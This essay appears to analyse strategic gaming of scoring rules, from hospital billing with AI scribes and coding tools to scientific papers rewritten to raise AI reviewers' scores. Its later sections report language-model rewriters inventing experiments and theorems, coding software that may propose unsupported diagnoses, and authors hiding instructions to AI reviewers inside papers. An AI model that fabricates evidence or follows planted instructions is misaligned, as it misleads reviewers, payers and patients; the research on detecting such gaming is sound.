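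Suppose the evaluator hides a cutoff of 0.8 and everyone guesses 0.75. A deserving submitter at 0.70 raises her report to 0.75, at a cost of 0.25, and is rejected. Another at 0.78 thinks she is already safe, reports truthfully and is also rejected. The guess was only 0.05 too low, but every deserving submitter below 0.8 loses her place, and they make up a fifth of all submitters.

| Actual cutoff | Cutoff submitters believe in | Deserving people rejected | Undeserving people accepted |
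|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 (public) | none | none |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 20% | none |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 5% | none |
| 0.6 | 0.6 (public) | none | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | none | none |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | none | 15% |

Guessing too high does less harm, because a submitter who overshoots is still accepted. With a guess of 0.85, the only deserving people who lose out are those below 0.65, who don't try because they think they can't be accepted.

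Hiding the rule helps an evaluator that uses a cutoff of 0.6, the right one for honest reports, because undeserving people who would otherwise have gamed their way in guess the rule wrong and fail. Ghalme and colleagues also found a simulated population in which hiding the rule improved accuracy.

"Strategic Classification in the Dark" proves that when hiding the rule changes a submitter's result, it always turns an acceptance into a rejection. Hiding the rule therefore makes the evaluator less accurate if most of the people affected deserve acceptance. Most of them must be deserving if they number more than twice the mistakes the evaluator would make with a public rule, because those mistakes already include every undeserving person in the group.

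Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lender, to estimate how much secrecy increases errors in a more realistic setting. They simulated borrowers who each inferred the rule from a sample of other people's results, and a lender that used Hardt and colleagues' method to allow for gaming. When the samples were small, secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points. Even with 4,096 examples per borrower, the increase was about 4 points. With the smallest samples, the hidden rule refused about half of the creditworthy borrowers whom the public rule would have approved. The size of these effects is uncertain because the study simulated borrowers' responses and used Prosper's own credit grades as a proxy for creditworthiness.

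The researchers also used Prosper's social network to see what individual borrowers might have inferred from their contacts. One borrower would have got her loan by applying honestly, but all but one of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and was turned down.

An evaluator that hides its rule also makes its submitters harder to predict. If it knew that everyone believed the cutoff was 0.75, it could lower the real cutoff from 0.8 to 0.75 and reduce its error rate from 20% to 5%. But it usually can't see what people believe.

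Shao and colleagues examined an evaluator that learns its rule from a stream of submitters who know only its past rules. The submitters respond to a weighted average of those rules, in which each counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it. In the worst case, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9, though typical losses could be much smaller. The evaluator also learns less from each rejection. People who cannot meet a public rule have no reason to change their reports, so rejected reports are honest, but people who don't know the current rule may alter their reports and still be rejected.

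### Groups that learn from different peers

People who learn from their friends can learn only about the ways their friends differ. If nobody an applicant knows has ever had a mortgage, she cannot learn from their results how a lender treats mortgages. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021) model two groups that infer a scoring rule this way. Their model treats every change a submitter makes as real, so responding to the rule can raise or lower true quality.

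In one of their examples, quality depends on three features with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group can learn how the evaluator rewards the first and third features, and the other can learn how it rewards the second and third. Scoring people by the true weights leads the two groups to raise their combined quality by 1.11. Giving all three features equal weight raises it by 1.15, because this puts more weight on the third feature, the only one that both groups know to work on. An evaluator that wants to encourage improvement may therefore choose a rule that predicts quality less well.

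One group's quality can fall if the groups also differ in how hard it is to change their features. Bechavod and colleagues give an example in which only one of two features matters for quality. The evaluator penalises the other because this leads the first group to improve. The second group sees only the penalty, so its members reduce the penalised feature, which for them also reduces the useful one. When changing features is equally hard for both groups, or harder for one by a constant factor, neither group's quality falls, but one may still improve much more than the other. In simulations with Taiwanese credit data, the gains of borrowers aged 25 or under differed from those of older borrowers by 0.34 on the model's scale, while the gains of education groups differed by only 0.05.

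Groups that can change their features easily don't always benefit from secrecy. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) models submitters who receive a distorted version of the rule. If they fully believe it, the gap between groups can grow without limit as the distortion increases, and the group that can change more easily can suffer more, presumably because it acts more strongly on false information. If submitters also take their prior beliefs into account, the gap stays bounded.

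### Who effectively moves first

Zrnic and colleagues argue that the order of moves depends on how quickly each side adapts, and that the slower side is in effect the leader. A spam filter that stays in place for months gives spammers time to find the messages that best evade it, so its designer has to plan for those messages. But if the filter retrains every few hours and spammers rewrite their messages once a week, the spammers have to plan for the filter's response.

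Both submitters and the evaluator can do better when submitters commit first. Suppose an evaluator predicts quality by multiplying a single feature by a weight. The correct weight for honest reports is 1, the feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and all submitters can inflate it by up to 2 units. If the evaluator commits first, everyone inflates by 2 and its best weight is 0.2, so each submitter gains 0.4 points. If submitters commit first, they know that the evaluator will respond to an inflation of m with a weight of 1/(1 + m²). Their gain is largest when they inflate by 1, which leads to a weight of 0.5 and a gain of 0.5. The evaluator's loss from gaming falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

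This result probably doesn't carry over to hospitals. The evaluator in the example can only change the weight, whereas Medicare can also subtract the average inflation, as it does with its 5.9% deduction for private plans. The result also requires submitters to limit their inflation together, and a single hospital has little reason to do so because the cuts in DRG weights caused by its inflation fall mostly on other hospitals.

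Even within Medicare, either administrators or hospitals can move faster. Administrators recalculate DRG weights every year, while many hospitals took more than a year to adopt the specific heart-failure codes. But administrators make major changes to the definition of a complication much less often, so hospitals have years to adapt to each one.

### Whether to keep a rule secret

The argument for secrecy is strongest when submitters have few ways to learn the rule and the evaluator has built it on honest reports. Disclosing part of a rule may work better than publishing or hiding all of it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that an evaluator can become more accurate by releasing some true information, if that information helps qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to do the same. For instance, an employer might announce that it will test applicants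 on statistics but keep the questions private.

However, outsiders can often learn a secret rule from its results, which is why Hardt and colleagues warned in their original paper, as quoted by Ghalme and colleagues, that "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem". Suppose half of the submitters in the worked example pay an adviser who knows the cutoff. If it is 0.6, where secrecy helps most, the adviser's undeserving clients between 0.4 and 0.6 get in, and they make up 10% of all submitters. If it is 0.8 and everyone else guesses 0.75, all the deserving clients get in, but half of the deserving people without an adviser are rejected.

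People also find it hard to challenge a rule they cannot see. Hospitals and insurers can cite published reporting rules when they argue over anaemia codes, but an applicant rejected by a secret score has nothing similar to cite. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives Americans who are refused credit the right to know the specific reasons. Each explanation reveals something about the lender's rule, so an evaluator that has to justify its decisions cannot keep its rule completely secret.

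For decisions that affect people's income or careers, these arguments favour publishing the criteria and choosing a rule that still works once people know it. Secrecy is easier to defend for details that honest submitters don't need, such as which bills an auditor will check.

### Practising on the evaluator's own model

When the evaluator is a widely sold language model, a submitter can practise on it much as a hospital coder can with a grouper. An applicant or author can pay for access to the same model, or a similar one, and have it score successive drafts in private. Without that access, a submitter usually has to make a real submission to test a rule, which takes time and leaves a record with the evaluator.

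Private queries can reveal a cutoff quickly. If a copy returns only yes or no, each well-chosen query halves the range that could contain the cutoff. Five queries locate a cutoff between 0 and 1 to within about 0.03, and ten to within 0.001. Someone with a copy can also test changes to her own application, while the simulated Prosper borrowers had to learn from whatever outcomes other people had received.

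An author can game a rule without understanding it. Even the company that trained a language model may be unable to explain why the model scores one abstract higher than another, but the author can write ten versions and submit the one that scores highest.

Whoever runs an evaluator can still hide its instructions, its exact model version and any other evidence it uses. Scores may also vary between runs, whereas a grouper always puts the same codes in the same group. Averaging 25 independent scores cuts the random variation to a fifth, but it does not correct a consistent difference between the copy and the real evaluator. If the copy's cutoff is 0.75 and the real one is 0.8, a submitter who aims for exactly 0.75 will fail. She can protect herself by aiming 0.05 higher, which adds 0.25 to her cost in the worked example but almost nothing if a language model does the rewriting.

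Easy access to practice could narrow the gap between applicants with well-informed friends or paid advisers and those without. But applicants who don't know which model the employer uses, or who never think of testing a draft, would be at a new disadvantage.

Practice also lets submitters adapt faster than many evaluators. An author can test and revise a paper in an afternoon, while a conference may keep the same model and instructions for a whole review round. In Zrnic and colleagues' terms, the conference moves first and should choose its instructions assuming that authors will practise against something close to them. Switching to a newer model gives it little protection if authors can buy access to that model the day it is released.

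## AI coding tools and the falling cost of gaming

Writing an accurate bill takes work. Before a hospital can charge for a patient's diabetes, the chart generally has to contain a blood-sugar result in the diabetic range or a record of the diagnosis from an earlier visit. Without either, the coder has to leave diabetes off the bill, even if the patient has had it for 20 years. If the chart is unclear, she can send the doctor a question, which takes time for both of them.

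Gowrisankaran and colleagues built a model of billing around this cost. It divides a hospital's patients into those who qualify for a higher-paid code and those who don't. The hospital uses the higher code for a qualifying patient if the extra payment is more than the cost of documenting the condition, and for a non-qualifying patient if the extra payment is more than the expected penalty plus the damage to the hospital's reputation. Outsiders see only the total number of higher codes, and a rise in the extra payment can increase both true and inflated ones. To tell the two apart, the researchers looked for events that changed the cost of documentation.

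Medicare's 2007 reform raised that cost by requiring more specific diagnoses, and electronic records lowered it for the hospitals that had them. In the latest version of their paper, Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that before the reform, hospitals used the higher codes slightly more often when the payment gap widened. An increase in the gap of one full unit of DRG weight, worth roughly $3,000 to $7,500 in 2008, was associated with a rise of 0.63 percentage points in the use of high codes. After the reform, wider gaps were no longer associated with more high codes. But hospitals with electronic records increased their use of high codes relative to other hospitals, by an estimated 1.25 percentage points (1.64 in an earlier version). They conclude that coding costs had become an important limit on what hospitals reported.

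The earlier version also estimated that Medicare would pay an extra $1.04 billion a year, about 0.7% of its spending on hospital admissions, if every hospital coded like the early adopters of electronic records.

Electronic records could also make false entries easier, because a doctor can copy old diagnoses into a new note. Jianjing Lin and Keith Joiner, two of the same researchers, tested this with 3.5 million Medicare audits of hospital claims from 2009 to 2015. Inflated bills should appear as overpayments, and undocumented conditions as underpayments. According to UMass Amherst's *Study of Medicare Claims Finds Electronic Medical Records Boost Hospital Bottom Lines*, underpayments were 11.7% lower at hospitals with advanced electronic records, and overpayments were no higher. Underpayments fell the most, by 49.6%, at for-profit hospitals, which had looked the most suspicious in the 1990s.

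This is good evidence that the software mainly led to fuller reporting, but it is not conclusive, because audits can miss a false diagnosis that is also in the chart. The evidence also predates current AI tools, which write and search the chart themselves.

### From conversation to claim

An *AI scribe* listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note of the medically relevant parts for the doctor to check and sign. *Coding software* reads the note alongside laboratory results, earlier notes and the list of known problems, then proposes further diagnoses that the hospital could bill, or combinations of diagnoses that would move the stay into a higher DRG tier. A coder reviews the proposals, or the software completes the coding alone, and the hospital sends the claim to the insurer.

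| Step | How hospitals did it before | What the tools make cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the note | The doctor typed or dictated it, often after hours | Recording details that came up in conversation |
| Searching the chart | A coder read through notes and test results | Finding conditions that nobody had listed |
| Getting the doctor's agreement | The coder sent a written question | Putting a ready-made diagnosis in front of the doctor |
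| Choosing the codes | The coder worked through the rules and ran the grouper | Comparing combinations of codes |

AI documentation tools save clinicians writing time, but unevenly. *Beyond Time Saved*, a review of research on these tools, cites a pooled analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate fall in documentation workload, though the results varied widely and the studies were generally weak. Some clinicians quoted in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* said AI scribes did not help them see more patients. Many valued the tools for making notes more complete and capturing the wording that insurers require.

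Cheaper searching may affect hospital bills more. Suppose, with invented figures, that one chart in 50 contains a real complication that nobody has listed, and that billing for it would bring in $1,500. If searching each chart takes $40 of a coder's time, finding a complication costs $2,000 on average, so the hospital doesn't look. If software can search a chart for $2, finding a complication costs $100 and the hospital gains $1,400.

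All the new codes in this example are accurate, but the payer's costs still rise. In *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact*, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI, 2026) also warns that AI-assisted coding tools could speed up the growth of coding intensity, and that this growth, "even if accurate", would push up health care costs.

A hospital can invent a diagnosis without searching for one, but it still needs a doctor to write it down. Gowrisankaran and colleagues recount an interview from Dafny's research in which a junior doctor said coding staff had asked her to replace "urinary tract infection" with "septicemia", a far more serious condition, because the hospital needed the money. She could recognise that request as improper and refuse it. Software can list the same suggestion among several reasonable ones, and a busy doctor may accept them all without intending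 to deceive anyone.

The remaining cost is the expected penalty, which AI tools could raise or lower. A fluent, detailed note makes a doubtful code easier to defend. But if the hospital keeps the recording of the visit, an auditor can compare the note with what the doctor and patient said.

### The Blue Cross and Blue Shield estimates

The maternity figures from the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers are the most detailed evidence insurers have published against these tools. At the fast-growing hospitals, postpartum anaemia codes tripled while transfusions rose by half, and neither changed much elsewhere.

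Wennberg and colleagues grouped the hospitals by how much their anaemia codes had grown, so the grouping itself accounts for part of the difference in codes. Comparing codes with transfusions is more informative. In the hospitals with fast-growing codes, the number of coded cases per transfusion rose from five to ten, while in the others it stayed at about seven. However, transfusion is only one possible treatment for anaemia.

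The audit of one outlier hospital system avoids this problem because the auditors read charts. They found that fewer than 20% of maternity cases met clinical criteria. The system's heavier use of the code extended beyond maternity. Across all its admissions, the share with this type of anaemia rose from 5.8% to 10.9% between 2022 and 2024, while the share at other hospitals in the same market rose from 4.5% to 5.1%.

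Wennberg and colleagues estimate that the anaemia code added $22 million to maternity spending over the three years. They also estimate that heavier coding caused about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024. To calculate the cost of coding, they compared actual spending with what it would have been if the proportion of complex cases had stayed at its earlier level. This method removes the effect of price increases, but it counts any real increase in illness as coding.

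The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents these insurers, has published larger estimates. *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, its press release on the March study, put the nationwide cost that may be tied to AI-enabled coding at about $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. In September the association estimated that a sharp increase in patients with complex diagnoses had cost its member companies $942 million between 2023 and 2025. The September figure covers only those companies, so it does not revise the national estimate.

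About 70% of the $942 million came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into better-paid categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The association argues that AI tools are well suited to finding these diagnoses because some, such as anaemia after major bowel surgery, can rest on a single laboratory value.

This suggests how a hospital could bill for many unsupported diagnoses without inventing any facts. A low blood count is a real finding, but on its own it does not meet the coding rules for a secondary diagnosis. Software that proposed anaemia after every low reading would find many cases that doctors had missed and many that an auditor would reject. The audit result fits what such a tool would produce, but Wennberg and colleagues do not report whether the hospital system used one.

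#### How much of the rise is due to AI

In the March study, Wennberg and colleagues infer AI's role from timing, vendors' announcements and surveys; they do not identify which hospitals used it. Nearly 33% of American hospitals reported using generative AI in 2024. In a smaller survey of 43 non-profit respondents that autumn, 60% were testing or had fully deployed AI scribes, and 45% autonomous coding. One vendor advertises an extra $13,000 a year per clinician from its scribe, and another promises that its coding software will return five times its cost from the first day.

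The timing fits AI adoption less well than the study suggests. The study describes 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before significant AI adoption. At the tenth of hospitals with the biggest increase in complex cases, the share of such cases rose from 46.8% to 54.2% by the last quarter of 2023, and to 59.8% by early 2025. More than half of the increase therefore came before the period of heavier AI use. A few hospitals had begun using the tools in 2023, but they are unlikely to account for that much of the increase.

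Hospitals have also changed their coding this quickly without generative AI, as when their use of one specific heart-failure code surged after 2016. Rapid growth in a single code is therefore weak evidence that AI caused it.

News coverage has sometimes dropped these qualifications. The Reuters headline *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) attributes the whole sum to the tools. The association's own analysis attributes it to increased recording of complex conditions and claims only that AI contributed.

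All of these estimates come from organisations that pay hospital bills. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee, which also pays hospital bills, similarly found that its spending on a blood problem in new mothers rose by more than $2.6 million between 2021 and 2024 while the expected treatments stayed roughly flat.

#### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association said that the September analysis "lacks the context needed" to assess how the tools affect quality, access or spending. Besides its argument about older and sicker patients, the association says in its fact sheet that changes in coding guidelines have increased the reporting of specific diagnoses. It also points out that doctors and hospitals remain legally responsible for the codes, whatever the software proposes, and that people still need to check them.

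Changes in coding practice explain the rise in complex cases better than an ageing population does. Ageing is a poor explanation for anaemia in maternity wards, and it does not explain why complex cases rose three times as fast at a tenth of hospitals as at the rest. Companies that sell the coding tools make a related argument in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026), insisting that their products correct years of under-documentation. This is plausible for hospitals that started well below their peers, but it is hard to reconcile with an audit in which four-fifths of the cases failed.

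The hospitals have also acknowledged that the software can make mistakes. In a March letter to Medicare's administrators, the American Hospital Association (2026) recommended that vendors test coding tools for hallucinations, which are outputs that the patient's record does not support.

### Evidence from doctors' visits

Unlike the insurers, researchers at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) knew when each doctor started using an AI scribe. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) studied 1,565 doctors there from January 2023 to April 2025, of whom 698 adopted a scribe. They compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change among doctors who had not adopted one. Before adoption, the two groups' billing had moved in parallel.

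After adoption, doctors saw 0.80 more patients a week and billed 1.81 more relative value units, the units of work that Medicare uses to set doctors' fees. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the extra units are worth $3,044 a year per doctor. UCSF reports these increases as 2.8% more visits and 5.8% more billed work, so about half of the extra billing came from seeing more patients and the other half, roughly 3%, came from billing more for each visit.

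The extra visits are real work, but the extra billing per visit could reflect upcoding, more accurate coding or additional care, and Holmgren and colleagues say more research is needed to tell which. Longer visits are an unlikely explanation because the comparison accounted for visit length. The doctors also chose whether to use a scribe, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

Insurers did not deny a larger share of the adopters' claims. According to UCSF's summary, this suggests that the AI-written notes met insurers' standards, but either gaming or fuller reporting could produce the same result. An insurer that decides from the bill and the note will approve a well-written exaggeration as readily as a well-written true account. The study also ended before some insurers began automatically cutting payments for high-level claims.

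Other studies of scribes have weaker designs. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* looked at six large health systems that had announced the use of scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for existing ones. The study had no comparison group, and most of the period came before scribes were common. Billing rules also changed in 2021, when they began to base a visit's level on medical decision-making or total time, with less weight on the written history and examination. In Trilliant's own national data, the second-highest level alone rose from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits by existing patients at doctors' offices between 2018 and 2023.

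Trilliant argues that fraud is an unlikely explanation because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. But hospitals that buy the same software could make the same errors without conspiring. If a product's threshold for suggesting a diagnosis is too low, every hospital that accepts its suggestions will overcode.

Health systems and vendors have reported larger effects than the UCSF study. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite Riverside Health in Virginia, where billed work rose by 11% and the number of diagnoses per visit that were relevant to risk scores rose by 14%. At Texas Oncology, doctors using scribes recorded 4.1 diagnoses per visit, up from 3.0. Dai and colleagues caution that such increases often reflect real details that busy doctors used to leave out.

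They also describe a check that could distinguish the two: draw visits at random and compare the audio with the signed note. If the doctor and patient discussed a diagnosis that older notes would have omitted, including it is fuller reporting. If the conversation, the tests and the earlier record don't support a diagnosis in the note, it is probably an error or gaming. None of the studies of scribes described here made this comparison.

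### Automated downcoding

Insurers expect coding intensity to keep rising. In a survey reported by AJMC (2026), actuaries at 27 health plans ranked the use of AI to increase providers' revenue first among the forces pushing up costs in 2027. Insurers have responded by using AI to audit claims and issue denials, according to *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* (Gale, 2026).

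One countermeasure is *downcoding*, in which the insurer pays for a lower level of care than the doctor billed. Doctors bill most office visits at one of five levels. In October 2025, the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering many claims at the top two levels by one level, unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. Dai and colleagues report that Aetna Better Health has carried out similar reviews.

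The American Hospital Association complains that such programmes often cut payments without anyone reading the medical record, and that hospitals then have to appeal to get paid for care they have already given. It says insurers often reverse their decisions on appeal. These reversals show that some cuts are wrong, but not how many, because providers presumably appeal the cases they are most likely to win.

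The association also accuses insurers of describing their members as sick when the government pays them by risk score and as healthier when hospitals bill them. Evidence on private Medicare plans gives this accusation some support, but it does not show that the hospitals' codes are right, because insurers and hospitals can both overcode.

Small cuts are hard to challenge. Trilliant gives $10 to $40 as the typical difference between neighbouring visit levels. If an appeal takes $50 of staff time (an invented figure), it costs more than the cut, so no doctor will appeal a single one, even if the original code was right. The insurer then takes money from doctors who coded correctly as well as from those who exaggerated. If AI can write an appeal for $5, both groups will appeal, and the insurer will have to process many more disputes. PHTI warns of this kind of outcome, in which automation on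 both sides increases activity without reducing costs.

Downcoding also gives honest doctors a reason to buy the tools. A doctor who treats complicated patients but writes brief notes may have been paid correctly before. Under a rule that demands clear support for every high-level visit, she loses money until her notes are as thorough as those of colleagues with scribes. As in the mathematical model, when the cost of gaming falls, the rule becomes stricter and deserving submitters face higher costs.

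Clinics that cannot afford the tools may lose the most. Dai and colleagues point out that insurers can also respond by cutting their basic rates when contracts come up for renewal. A large health system with specialist coding staff can adopt an AI scribe early, earn more for a few years and then absorb the cut. A small practice that adopts one later, or never, gets the lower rate without having earned the extra income first.

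## Authors and AI reviewers of scientific papers

AI has made scientific papers easier to write, as it has medical records, and a growing share of papers have an AI model among their reviewers. At the large conferences where computer scientists publish much of their work, several reviewers read each paper, list its strengths and weaknesses and usually give it a score. Senior committee members then decide which papers to accept. The underlying quality is that of the research, but reviewers see only the authors' account of it.

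### AI reviews at two conferences

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to judge them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a trial at the conference, a language-model system wrote one clearly labelled review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. This took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

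The system worked through each paper in stages, looking for errors in its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. In a separate test, the researchers planted 783 errors in published papers. The system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single simple prompt. It caught 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the significance errors, which suggests that it would miss inflated claims of importance more often than faulty mathematics.

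A voluntary survey of authors and committee members drew 5,834 responses. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead for spotting technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

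Some respondents feared that authors would start writing for the AI. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) reports that the organisers tested for robustness to adversarial inputs. Authors also had little to gain from gaming the pilot, because its AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

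Reviewers also use AI on their own initiative, and those reviews do come with scores. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that detection software classified 15,899 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), or 21%, as fully AI-written. Emi's company sells the software, but two checks support the figure. In Emi's test on ICLR reviews from 2022, the software labelled none as fully AI-written. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found 58 reviews that authors had publicly accused of being AI-written, and the software had flagged 50 of them.

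ICLR papers had about four reviews each. If the AI-written ones were spread at random, about three in five papers received at least one.

### Paper laundering

Baumann and colleagues tested whether authors could raise an AI reviewer's score by having a language model rewrite their papers. They picked 60 ICLR 2026 papers at random and had an AI reviewer review each one and score it from 1 to 10. They then gave a second model the paper's full text, the review and the score, and instructed it to revise the paper to get a higher score. The AI reviewer then scored the new version. Nobody ran new experiments or corrected the second model's work, and each rewrite cost about $0.25.

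The researchers tried four versions of the instructions, two rewriters (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Across the 24 combinations, a single rewrite raised the score by an average of 0.45 points. The reviewers' instructions defined 4 as just below the acceptance threshold and 6 as just above it, so the gain is a little less than a quarter of that distance and would matter mainly for borderline papers.

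The scores Claude gave also rose, though they tended to rise less than the GPT reviewers' scores, so authors may not need to know which model will review their paper. GPT-5.4 was a more effective rewriter than GPT-5.1 with all three reviewers. Better models could therefore make gaming easier as well as make reviewers harder to fool.

Baumann and colleagues use the term *paper laundering* for a cosmetic rewrite that raises a paper's AI review score without improving its science. The rewriters added 78% more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", than they removed, and 45% more words of emphasis, such as "robust".

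Conference rules generally permit this because they let authors use language models to write. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) explicitly allows such use in its 2026 call for papers, while ICLR requires authors to disclose it. An author can therefore launder a paper openly and describe the laundering as help with the writing. Some authors have instead hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Most conferences forbid this and reject the paper as punishment.

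Some of the rewriters' changes would break the rules, however. Baumann and colleagues read five of the papers that had gained at least a point and found that most of the changes were stylistic. But one paper now included an invented experiment with accuracy figures, and another a theorem that nothing in the original proved. The instructions encouraged such additions, because they told the rewriters to fix every weakness and add missing comparisons without giving them any new data. The average rise of 0.45 points therefore reflects both better presentation and invented content, in unknown proportions.

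The rewritten papers also became more alike. The researchers compared the papers' abstracts and introductions using a model that turns text into numbers representing its content and style. Average similarity between papers rose by 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529, where 1 is the maximum. Polished writing used to be a rough sign of a careful author because it took effort, but it is a weaker sign when anyone can buy it for $0.25.

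If a conference accepts a fixed share of papers and every author launders, the score needed for acceptance will rise. Authors whose scores rise by an average amount will be no better off than before, and anyone who declined to launder would fall behind. The same result follows in the mathematical model when gaming becomes easy and the evaluator raises its cutoff.

### Ten rounds of editing

Hatzel and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of cosmetic changes. They used 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for computational linguistics conferences. About a third of the papers had been unsuccessful. In each of ten rounds, the same model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed the paper and then made one type of edit from a fixed list. A separate check blocked edits not on the list.

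The researchers compared three sets of editing instructions. The first allowed only cosmetic changes. The second was based on Baumann and colleagues' prompt, without the parts that might lead to substantive changes. The third also allowed the editor to invent experiments, results and citations. As a control, the model scored the unedited papers ten times.

| Instructions | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose | Rises minus falls |
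|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 28% | 45% | 27% | −1 point |
| Adapted laundering prompt | 25% | 44% | 31% | +5 points |
| Fabrication allowed | 28% | 36% | 36% | +7 points |
| Cosmetic edits only | 22% | 42% | 36% | +14 points |

Scores rose for 36% of the papers given cosmetic edits, but they also rose for 27% of the unedited control papers. More than half of the control papers' scores changed. Editing added about 9 percentage points to the share that rose and reduced the share that fell by about 6. The average gain was only about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it was too consistent to be chance.

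Papers that human reviewers had rejected gained the most from cosmetic editing. Their scores rose in 42% of cases and fell in 19%, compared with 33% and 24% for accepted papers. The weaker papers may have had more room to improve in presentation.

Allowing the model to fabricate material helped less than cosmetic editing, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the invented material may have contradicted the rest of the paper, or that safety training made the model less likely to invent evidence. The second explanation is only partly convincing, because although the model rarely falsified figures, its most common edit was to describe additional experiments or comparisons, whether or not anyone had performed them.

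Checks for fabricated results would therefore miss the most effective kind of editing in this study, much as Medicare audits miss overpayments for accurate diagnoses.

### Why the results differ

Baumann and colleagues found a clear rise in nearly every combination they tried, but when Hatzel and colleagues adapted their prompt, it had no statistically significant effect. One likely reason is that the original prompt asked for new content and the adapted one did not. The original study's rewriters also revised the whole paper at once, while Hatzel and colleagues' editor made one type of change at a time.

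The scoring differed too. Baumann and colleagues' reviewers could use tenths of a point on a ten-point scale, so small improvements showed up, whereas ACL Rolling Review uses half-points on a five-point scale. Qwen's scores were also unstable. When it read each unedited paper three times with the prompt used in the editing experiment, its scores differed for 79% of papers. Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

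Neither study had human reviewers judge the edited papers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from gaming. Hatzel and colleagues' cosmetic editor mostly clarified and reorganised the text, which might help a human reader as much as an AI one. If so, some of the higher scores were deserved. Baumann and colleagues reply that laundering tailors papers to the AI reviewer's preferences and makes them more alike, even where it makes them clearer. This is a reason to worry about the practice, but it does not show that human reviewers would have scored the papers differently.

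A better test would have human reviewers score both versions of each paper without knowing which was which. If AI scores rose and human scores did not, that would be good evidence of gaming. Hatzel and colleagues call for a study of this kind.

Both experiments also gave the rewriter an AI review to work from. Real authors don't see a conference's reviews before they submit, but they can test drafts on a similar model. ICML encouraged authors to seek AI feedback, and its organisers report that a Google tool generated comments on about 4,500 papers before the 2026 deadline.

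### Papers written by AI

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared AI reviewers with human judges, but on papers that AI had written from scratch. The researchers had an AI system write a matching paper from the keywords of each of 100 human-written ICLR submissions. The system predicted results instead of running experiments, and the researchers capped its claimed improvements at the size of those in the matching human paper.

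All three AI reviewers gave the AI-written papers higher average scores than the human-written ones. The difference was 0.33 points out of 10 for GPT-5.5, 0.17 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.14 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. DeepSeek models wrote all the AI-written papers, so self-preference cannot fully explain the higher scores.

The researchers then showed the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead to 13 people with graduate training in computer science. Two people judged each pair, without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgements and the AI-written one in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

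These percentages amount to 17 judgements against 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also chose the pairs in which the AI reviewers were most likely to have overrated the AI-written paper, so we can infer little about the other 85 pairs. The result does suggest that people did not share the AI reviewers' strongest preferences.

The AI reviewers gave higher scores to papers whose results nobody had measured. A human reader might make the same mistake, because a well-written paper gives few clues about whether an experiment took place.

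In another test, Li and colleagues had a model polish human-written papers without changing their reported results. Polishing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94. This is some of the clearest evidence that AI reviewers reward style, although the polishing may also have made the papers easier to understand.

Revising papers in response to AI reviews fixed some real problems. Human annotators looked at 174 criticisms that authors could address by changing the text, and found that the revised papers had addressed 81. Part of the rise in scores after revision may therefore have been deserved.

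AI reviewers also seemed to undervalue papers about the failures and risks of AI systems. Li and colleagues paired these with papers that proposed new methods and had received the same scores from human reviewers. The AI reviewers scored the papers about failures and risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. Authors who noticed this could present a failure as an achievement or avoid the topic, which would be the kind of damage Campbell's law describes.

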